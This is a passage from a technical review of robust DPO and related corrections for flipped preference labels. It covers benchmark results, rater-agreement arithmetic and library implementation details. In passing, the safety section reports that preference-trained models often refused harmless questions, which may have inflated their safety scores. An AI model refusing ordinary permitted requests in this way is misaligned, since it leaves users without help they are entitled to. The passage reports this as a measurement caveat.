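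| TL;DR, win rate against DPO on flipped labels | 20 / 30 / 40 | 50 by definition | 39.1 / 37.8 / 42.6 | 66.4 / 70.7 / 70.6 | 73.8 / 76.3 / 74.8 | Not given with the results |
| Anthropic dialogue, same measure | 20 / 30 / 40 | 50 by definition | 39.6 / 39.6 / 45.4 | 62.6 / 66.3 / 61.1 | 72.4 / 80.4 / 62.0 | Not given with the results |
| UltraFeedback, win rate against DPO on unflipped labels | 10 / 20 / 30 | 45.9 / 41.7 / 34.5 | 43.9 / 36.6 / 29.9 | 49.4 / 46.6 / 40.0 | 53.4 / 53.7 / 55.1 | True injected rate |
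| Simulation, random flips, relative error (lower is better) | 10 to 40, averaged | 0.632 | not tested | 0.406 | 0.381 | Tuned on clean validation data |
| Simulation, feature-dependent flips, relative error | 10 to 40, averaged | 0.666 | not tested | 0.556 | 0.526 | Tuned on clean validation data |

rDPO beat plain DPO in every row and at every flip rate. cDPO did worse than plain DPO on film reviews without PPO, TL;DR, dialogue and UltraFeedback, as the earlier calculation predicts: smoothing shrinks margins that the flips have already shrunk. On UltraFeedback, where it had the true rate, it lost 2 to 5 points. Its protection against memorisation evidently wasn't worth much in one or two passes through the data.

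The PKU-SafeRLHF results are less informative about either correction. With about 3,000 test pairs, each win rate has a standard error of 0.9 points, and rDPO's lead over DPO is only 0.9 to 2.3 points. As flips increased from zero to 30%, the win rate fell by 2.4 points for DPO, 2.6 for cDPO and 3.6 for rDPO, which doesn't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that cDPO and rDPO slow the damage from flips. rDPO did better when a separate safety classifier, MD-Judge, was used. The share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts rose by 12 points for DPO, 11 for cDPO and 8 for rDPO.

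On UltraFeedback, rDPO recovered about 85% of the win rate that DPO lost when 10% of labels were flipped, 59% at 20% and 35% at 30%. This decline fits the theory, since an unbiased loss is correct on average but can't recover the information lost to the flips. At a 30% flip rate, 19,852 labels carry at most as much information as about 3,200 clean ones, so even a perfect correction would leave rDPO with much less to learn from than DPO had with clean labels.

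### Why rDPO leads in 2024 and trails in 2026

Much of the change comes from the methods rDPO was compared with. In 2024, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared it with DPO, cDPO, IPO and SLiC. In all three later papers, rDPO still has higher win rates than DPO and cDPO, and it also beats IPO in the two that include IPO. The methods that beat rDPO are newer, and they mostly assess pairs individually or limit the influence of pairs with high losses.

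The tests can rule out some explanations for why these methods do better. Uneven injected flips are not the cause, because all three papers flipped the language models' labels at random. A wrong guess of the injected rate is not the whole cause either, because on UltraFeedback rDPO was given the true rate and still trailed RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, by 4 points at 10% flips and 15 points at 30%.

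Training length explains little, because the 2024 test made 1.6 passes through the data and the later ones made one or two. On UltraFeedback, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO scored about 39 after one epoch, while all the other methods, including rDPO and DPO, scored between 29.3 and 30.4, so rDPO's lead over DPO appeared only in the second epoch. This fits the earlier point that the losses push in nearly the same direction while margins are small. None of these tests trained rDPO for many passes, when memorisation should hurt it most.

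Researchers may take more care with their own method than with a baseline, and in each of the later papers the proposed method comes first or ties for first. But favoritism can't explain all of rDPO's shortfall, because rDPO also loses to methods the researchers had no stake in. Dr. DPO beats it by 10 to 11 points in the PKU-SafeRLHF test. Dr. DPO also beats rDPO in five of the six comparisons by Qu and colleagues when ties count as half a win. PLC-DPO, run with the settings its developers had released, matched RW-DPO in a paper that proposes RW-DPO.

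Tuning is harder to assess. Luo and colleagues did only modest tuning of RW-DPO, choosing its cut-off from three values in a single run, but their training recipe came from the PLC-DPO benchmark and may not suit rDPO. Liu and colleagues gave all methods the same β and learning rate. This is fair in one sense, but losses with different gradient weights can need different values. Their DPO model hardly changed during training, with a win rate on unflipped data of 44%, compared with 40% for the model before any fine-tuning. A method that simply changed the model more could therefore appear robust to noise.

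The best-supported explanation for rDPO's near-perfect result in 2024 is that its data was easier. The film-review task has one simple quality to learn, no pairs that are hard to rank, and a reward that cannot exceed 1. The later datasets have none of these advantages. Running Dr. DPO, PLC-DPO and RW-DPO on the film reviews would test this explanation directly. If they also reached 0.99, the 2024 result would show only that the task was easy enough for any reasonable correction to succeed.

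### Removing bias or pushing harder

The constant that rDPO adds to DPO's gradient weight removes the bias from flipped labels if the assumed flip rate is right. At any positive assumed rate, it also makes every pair push the model harder towards its recorded label. Either effect could explain a better score for rDPO. A gain from removing bias should depend on how well the assumed rate matches the true one and disappear on clean labels, whereas a gain from the harder push should be similar without flips.

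The PKU-SafeRLHF results favor the second explanation. rDPO led DPO by 2.3 points with no injected flips and by only about 1 point at each higher rate. On larger models, also without injected flips, the gain was much bigger:

| Model | DPO win rate | cDPO win rate | rDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 44.2 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | 72.9 | 81.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 59.5 | 82.1 |
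| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 82.7 |

On the three larger models, cDPO ranks last and rDPO first, which is the order a stronger push would produce. The measure may contribute to this order, because a model that refuses more requests looks safer. Liu and colleagues found that all their preference-trained versions of Llama-3.2-3B often refused harmless questions. But the original labels surely contain some errors, so removing bias could explain part of the gain.

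The simulations by Luo and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. Luo and colleagues report both the relative error and the angle between the estimated and true parameter vectors. With random flips, the average angle was 0.383 radians (about 22 degrees) for both DPO and rDPO. Since the direction of the parameters determines which response ranks higher, rDPO ranked responses no better on average. The whole improvement in relative error, from 0.632 for DPO to 0.406 for rDPO, came from a better length for the estimated vector.

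Rescaling the DPO estimates can give the same improvement without rDPO. At its best length, a vector at angle a to the true parameter vector has a relative error of sin(a), so rescaling each DPO estimate to its best length would reduce the average error to at most 0.37, slightly better than rDPO. For feature-dependent flips, the angles are 0.591 and 0.592, and rescaled DPO would have an error of at most 0.56, which matches rDPO. In a log-linear language model, lowering β rescales the learned log-ratios in exactly this way.

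The obvious baseline for rDPO is therefore DPO with a lower β, not the same β. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues didn't run this control on the film reviews, where they used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.001 for DPO, cDPO and rDPO. Liu and colleagues didn't run it either. The correction can still be useful, because if the model can set each pair's margin freely, flips shrink strong preferences proportionally more than weak ones, and no single β can repair both.

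Changing DPO's learning rate would affect only how quickly it approaches its final margins, while changing β would affect how far those margins take the model from its reference. DPO's reward on the film reviews stayed at 0.88 from step 600 to step 1,000, so slow learning was probably not the problem. A lower β might well have been enough, because all the preferences were certain and the flips shrank every margin by the same amount.

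A good experiment would train DPO and rDPO at several values of β and several learning rates, choose the best of each on clean validation data, and compare them at similar distances from the reference model. If the gap closed, rDPO's advantage would come from the effective strength of its training. If rDPO still did better, and the assumed flip rate that worked best rose with the injected rate, that would be good evidence that rDPO helps by removing the bias from flipped labels. Running rDPO with a fixed positive assumed flip rate on error-free synthetic labels would also help.

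A third possibility is that rDPO helps by weighting pairs more evenly. DPO gives a label that contradicts the model by a margin of 3 about 20 times the weight of a label that agrees by the same margin. Under rDPO with a 20% flip rate, the ratio is only 3.4. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO becomes unstable when a few contradicting pairs dominate each update, and report that limiting high losses was the more effective half of their method. rDPO may have a weaker version of the same benefit, even though it raises the absolute weight of every pair. Testing this would require a loss with even weights but no correction for flips, such as the linear loss described earlier.

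### The missing comparison with the exact likelihood

None of these language-model tests includes the exact noisy likelihood with a fixed rate, although it needs the same input as rDPO. The simulations do include it, under the name of John Copas, and it did better than rDPO wherever there were flips:

| Simulation and measure | DPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, relative error | 0.632 | 0.406 | 0.385 | 0.381 |
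| Feature-dependent flips, relative error | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.530 | 0.526 |
| Flips only on clear-cut pairs, angle | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| No flips, relative error | 0.162 | 0.445 | 0.311 | 0.178 |

The difference is most striking in the third row, where flips fell only on pairs with a true margin of at least 3.5. The exact likelihood came close to the angle of 0.078 that plain DPO reached on corrected labels, while rDPO barely improved on plain DPO. These are the flips the exact likelihood handles best, because it gives almost no weight to a label that strongly contradicts the model. It did nearly as well as RW-DPO without estimating a separate weight for each pair.

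In the last row, both corrections assume flips that aren't there. rDPO's error was nearly three times DPO's and higher than its own average error under random flips. Luo and colleagues attribute the corrections' larger errors to the positive flip rate that both methods assume. These results strongly support setting the rate low when in doubt.

An experiment by Qu and colleagues hints at how the exact likelihood would perform in a language model. As a simple alternative to their learned weights, they multiplied each pair's DPO loss by σ(z), the model's probability for the recorded label. If training treats this factor as a constant at each step, as weighting methods normally do, the gradient weight is σ(z)σ(−z), which matches that of the exact likelihood, up to a constant factor, as its assumed flip rate approaches one half.

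Counting ties as half, this fixed weight scored 72, 77 and 68 against plain DPO on TL;DR at flip rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, while rDPO scored 66, 71 and 71. On dialogue, the fixed weight scored 73, 75 and 60, and rDPO scored 63, 66 and 61. The fixed weight, which doesn't require setting a flip rate, therefore beat rDPO at 20% and 30% and was about level or slightly behind at 40%. The exact likelihood with a sensible rate is worth testing properly, especially since it takes no more compute than rDPO.

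### What injected flips leave out

Random injected flips follow the model that rDPO assumes, so success on them confirms that the method works under its own assumptions, but doesn't show that annotators make mistakes in this way. The simulations with feature-dependent flips are a partial exception. In those, the estimates from all the methods pointed well away from the true preferences. Even RW-DPO's estimates were off by an average of 0.566 radians (32 degrees), compared with 9 degrees for a fit to the correct labels.

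The order of the flips can matter too. In a test on Pythia-2.8B, Liu and colleagues placed all the flipped pairs in the first 30% of training. At a 30% flip rate, this would make practically every early label wrong and leave every later one unflipped. Both DPO and CompassDPO did worse than with the same number of flips spread at random. A correction based only on the overall flip rate would treat the two cases identically. The test didn't include rDPO.

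Experimenters usually add flips to labels that already contain errors. If an rDPO user enters only the rate of added flips, the method corrects only for those flips, as it does when flips are added for privacy. With unlimited labels, rDPO would then learn the same model that plain DPO would learn from the original labels, errors included.

This changes how to read the UltraFeedback results, which compare each method with DPO on the original labels. rDPO with the injected rate is designed to match that baseline, so it can't be expected to score above 50. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO have no such target, and they scored 52.8 and 53.8 even with no injected flips. They may be correcting errors in the original labels, but their accuracy on clean preferences fell slightly, so they may just produce responses that the judge prefers. At 10% flips, RW-DPO leads rDPO by 4 points, not much more than its 2.8-point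 lead over plain DPO with no injected flips. At 30%, its lead over rDPO is 15 points, which is too large for that existing advantage to explain.

A classifier produced every label in the film-review test, so there were no hidden errors and the true flip rate was 40%. But the test avoids those errors by removing close calls, which real annotators face constantly and which make the flip rate so hard to estimate.

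## Preference data as collected: how noisy it is and what the corrections gain

Preference datasets don't come with a flip rate, so developers often judge their labels by how often two raters choose the same response. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the ROPO paper, compares the labels in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, with the choices of human annotators and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max. The humans judged 200 pairs, and the models judged those and 800 more. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, which Liang and colleagues read as a noise level of roughly 25–45%, though the flip rate could be much lower.

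### Converting agreement into a flip rate

Suppose that every pair has one clear answer and that two raters err independently, each at rate ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = (1 − ε)² + ε².

Solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 57% then implies a flip rate of 31%, and 76% implies 14%. The range of 25–45% is close to 1 − A, which would be the flip rate if only one of the two raters made errors. At 57% agreement, a flip rate of 31% requires at least 7 times as many labels as data without flips, while a rate of 43% (1 − A) requires about 50 times as many.

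Two raters need not be equally careful. If their error rates are ε₁ and ε₂, the formula becomes

2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂).

If the errors in a dataset's labels are independent of an AI judge's errors, and both are right more often than wrong, the labels' flip rate cannot exceed the rate at which the two disagree. Agreement of 76% is therefore consistent with any flip rate from zero, if the judge makes all the mistakes, to 24%, if it makes none. So 25–45% is better read as a set of upper limits than as an estimate. Llama-2-70B dates from 2023, and its own errors probably account for a good part of its disagreement with human labels.

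When agreement is near 50%, a small sample leaves the estimated flip rate very uncertain, because the square root is steep there. If the 57% agreement was measured on 200 pairs, its 95% interval is about 50% to 64%, which implies a flip rate between 24% and nearly 50%.

### Close calls and differences in taste

Close calls inflate this estimate, as they did in the earlier calculation with three annotators. Let p again be the clean probability that an annotator prefers the first response, and let D be the average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs. With equal error rates and independent choices,

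2A − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × D.

D equals 1 only if every preference is certain.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that reward differences follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Half of the pairs then have a preference closer than 79 to 21. The table shows what one would measure at several true flip rates. The last column is the share of labels that go against the majority's clean preference, which is what someone who knew every reward exactly would count as wrong:

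| True flip rate | Agreement A | Flip rate by the simple formula | Disagreement, 1 − A | Labels against the clean majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 19% | 30% | 22% |
| 5% | 66% | 22% | 34% | 25% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 37% | 28% |
| 20% | 57% | 31% | 43% | 33% |

In this example, annotators who never flip a label agree only 70% of the time. The lowest agreement figure for TL;DR, 57%, corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. The highest, 76%, could occur without any flips if rewards varied a little more. With a standard deviation of 3, unflipped labels agree 77% of the time.

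Liang and colleagues attribute the noise in preference labels to inherent differences between annotators' preferences, which aren't label flips either. If 80% of annotators like short summaries, 20% like detailed ones, and everyone labels accordingly, two random annotators agree on 68% of pairs that differ only in this respect, and the simple formula gives a flip rate of exactly 20%. With this rate, rDPO treats all the minority's labels as mistakes. The corrected preference for short summaries becomes 100% and the margin has no finite optimum, whereas plain DPO would have learned the 80–20 split.

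If raters share a misconception, the upper limit of 1 − A no longer holds. This is a particular worry when an AI judge checks labels that a similar model produced.

### Which rates are safe to assume

These figures are too loose to pick out a flip rate, but they can test a range of assumed rates, say from 0.05 to 0.2. For simplicity, let all pairs be equally hard. At 76% agreement, 86% of the labels on each pair favor the better response, whether the other 14% come from flips, close calls or a mixture. At 57% agreement, the share is 69%. With unlimited labels, rDPO would settle at these preference probabilities:

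| Assumed rate | At 57% agreement | At 76% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.20 | 0.81 | no finite optimum |

At the lower agreement rate, every assumed flip rate in the range is usable, although 0.2 could still be far too high if the annotators made no mistakes. At the higher agreement rate, assuming a flip rate of about 0.14 or more removes the optimum. Real datasets mix easy and hard pairs, so the easiest pairs lose their optimum at lower flip rates than the table suggests. Assumed rates of 0.05 to 0.1 therefore seem reasonable without further evidence, but 0.2 needs a specific reason, such as many mistakes on control pairs.

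### Judging labels with an ensemble of reward models

A developer without second opinions on its labels can use models instead. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of each label with an ensemble of reward models. A label has positive strength if the models on average give the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. A negative strength suggests the label is wrong.

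According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, Wang and colleagues showed that noise in real preference data harms the training of reward models. Besides the label smoothing mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues tried reversing some labels and adding an adaptive margin to the loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues didn't compare rDPO with either method and leave that question open.

A negative strength doesn't prove that anyone flipped the label. In the example with normally distributed rewards and no flips, a perfect ensemble would give negative strength to 22% of the labels, all of them honest choices on pairs where opinions differ. Reversing them would make the labels for every pair unanimous, just as dropping high-loss pairs can. A real ensemble is also trained on the labels it is meant to check. Training several models averages out differences in their random starting points, but all of them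 will learn a mistake that is common in the data.

The adaptive margin is more like rDPO. Suppose the logistic loss subtracts a label's strength m from the difference between the two predicted rewards. With many labels per pair, the predicted difference then settles at the log-odds of the observed labels plus m. Flips shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, and adding m stretches them more. But how much it stretches them depends on the scale of the ensemble's rewards rather than on a flip rate, so it isn't guaranteed to restore the clean preferences.

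### The Anthropic dialogue test

The best-known trial of rDPO on unaltered labels is the second experiment of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, which used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They started from GPT-2 large, fine-tuned on some of the dataset's chosen responses. Since nobody knows the flip rate of these data, they trained rDPO with assumed rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and compared accuracy on part of the test set, where 0.1 did best. They then trained plain DPO, and cDPO with a rate of 0.1.

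To compare the results, they asked a language model whether it preferred each trained model's response or the one marked as chosen in the dataset. They repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B and a stronger judge. The figures are percentage improvements in win rate over the starting model:

| Model trained | Judge | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 18.3 | 22.2 | 24.3 |
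| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 39.2 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe rDPO as significantly better than both DPO and cDPO, but the table has no error bars and the differences appear small. To two decimal places, the Llama-2-7B figures for cDPO, DPO and rDPO equal 65/166, 76/166 and 85/166, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that the starting model won 166 comparisons and the trained models won 231, 242 and 251. If there were 500 prompts, for example, the win rates would be 46%, 48% and 50%, and rDPO's lead over DPO would be about two points, with a standard error of around three.

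The percentages could also be differences in percentage points on a test of 166 prompts. rDPO's lead over DPO would still be nine responses, or about one standard error. A test with a multiple of 166 prompts would also fit the figures and would make the lead somewhat more reliable. The three methods rank in the same order for both models, which is only mild evidence of a real difference, because it would happen one time in six if all three were equally good.

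Tuning also favored rDPO. Its assumed flip rate was chosen from four values using test data, and cDPO then used the same rate. The best of four equally good runs typically beats their average by about one standard deviation of the noise between runs. Only part of this advantage would carry over from accuracy to win rate, but with a lead this small it could matter. A fairer test would have tried several rates for cDPO and several values of β for all three losses. For example, cutting DPO's β by a fifth would match the effect of an assumed rate of 0.1 on close preferences.

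The success of 0.1 is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong. It was the lowest rate that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried, apart from zero, which is plain DPO, so the best value could well be lower. The highest rate, 0.4, was at a disadvantage whatever the true flip rate, because at that setting rDPO has no finite optimum for pairs on which at least 60% of labels would agree. Most pairs in any useful dataset are probably like this.

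The judges also introduce noise. If their mistakes are random, they shrink the measured gaps between methods, and the true differences are larger than reported. Systematic biases are a bigger problem. For example, judges often favor longer responses, which would raise the score of whichever loss lengthens responses the most. Llama-2-13b-chat is also a weak judge by current standards, and because each model had a different judge, comparing the two rows doesn't establish whether rDPO helps larger models more.

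The benchmark contains errors too. If some labels are flipped, some "chosen" responses are the worse of their pair, and the starting model learned to imitate some of them. This affects all three methods equally, so it shouldn't change their ranking.

### Other results on unaltered labels

In the runs by Liu and colleagues without injected flips, covered in the previous section, the methods rank in the same order on three larger models. Together with the dialogue test, this makes it fairly likely that rDPO does better than plain DPO at the same β on data as collected. Neither test separates the effect of correcting wrong labels from the effect of pushing the model harder toward the labelled preferences.

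The UltraFeedback test by Luo and colleagues can't show whether either correction helps on preference data as collected. They set the flip rate in both corrections to the rate of flips they injected. With unaltered labels that rate is zero, so both losses reduce to plain DPO.

RE-PO also provides some evidence for the exact noisy likelihood. Cao and colleagues applied it to four preference losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and CPO) on Mistral and Llama 3 models. They report that it generally improved on the standard versions and raised AlpacaEval 2 win rates by up to 7.0%.

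That is the largest gain among several combinations of loss and model, so the typical gain must be smaller. Changing RE-PO's starting reliability, as described earlier, affects the length-adjusted win rate by almost as much. So the exact likelihood looks promising on real data, but a user who picks an unlucky starting value may see little of the benefit.

### What happens in the software

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, includes rDPO as the loss type `robust` and sets the assumed flip rate through `label_smoothing`. The default is 0.0, which reduces rDPO to plain DPO, so a user who selects `robust` and changes nothing else gets no correction. The manual lists zero as a valid value for `robust`, but EXO, another loss that uses the same setting, requires a value above zero. Adding that requirement to `robust` would prevent this mistake.

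Hugging Face's older manual described this setting for both cDPO and rDPO, and added to the confusion between them. Its entry for `robust` described how to "apply this conservative loss", although rDPO is the less conservative of the two. The current manual no longer mentions cDPO, so users can't tell from it whether the setting still smooths the default DPO loss.

Other libraries use the same name for the setting, including PyTorch's *DPOLoss*, which is based on TRL. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, also offers `robust` among its losses. According to its help text, the smoothing factor "helps prevent overconfidence", which is true in cDPO, but in rDPO the factor has the opposite effect.

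The size of the first gradient shows which loss is running. With the flip rate set to 0.1, it should be 1.25 times as large as plain DPO's under rDPO and 0.8 times as large under cDPO. If it is the same size, the setting has no effect. TRL logs the gradient's size before any clipping, so two one-step runs on the same batch are enough to check. The loss on the first batch can't be used for this, because all margins are zero at that point and DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give 0.69.

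This initial difference in size has little effect on training by itself, because TRL's default optimiser, AdamW, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any constant factor.

TRL makes three passes through the data by default, while the language-model tests in the previous section used at most two. Because the rDPO loss on a single label has no lower bound, memorised flips could start to do real damage in the third pass. A user of rDPO should probably begin with one pass and add more only if results on held-out data keep improving.

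The suggested flip rate is also based on little evidence. Hugging Face gives 0.1 as a typical value and attributes it to the rDPO paper, where it was the best of four rates for one small model on one dataset. It is a sensible choice given the agreement figures above, but it is not a measurement of how noisy preference data are.

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists a full configuration for reproducing the paper, with a flip rate of 0.1, a β of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001. This β is a tenth of TRL's default, and the learning rate is a thousand times the default. Even for adapters, which add a small set of new weights and train only those, the manual suggests a learning rate of about 0.00001. Someone who copied this configuration to fine-tune a larger model would be changing β and the learning rate along with adding the flip correction, so any difference from an earlier DPO run might have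 little to do with the correction.
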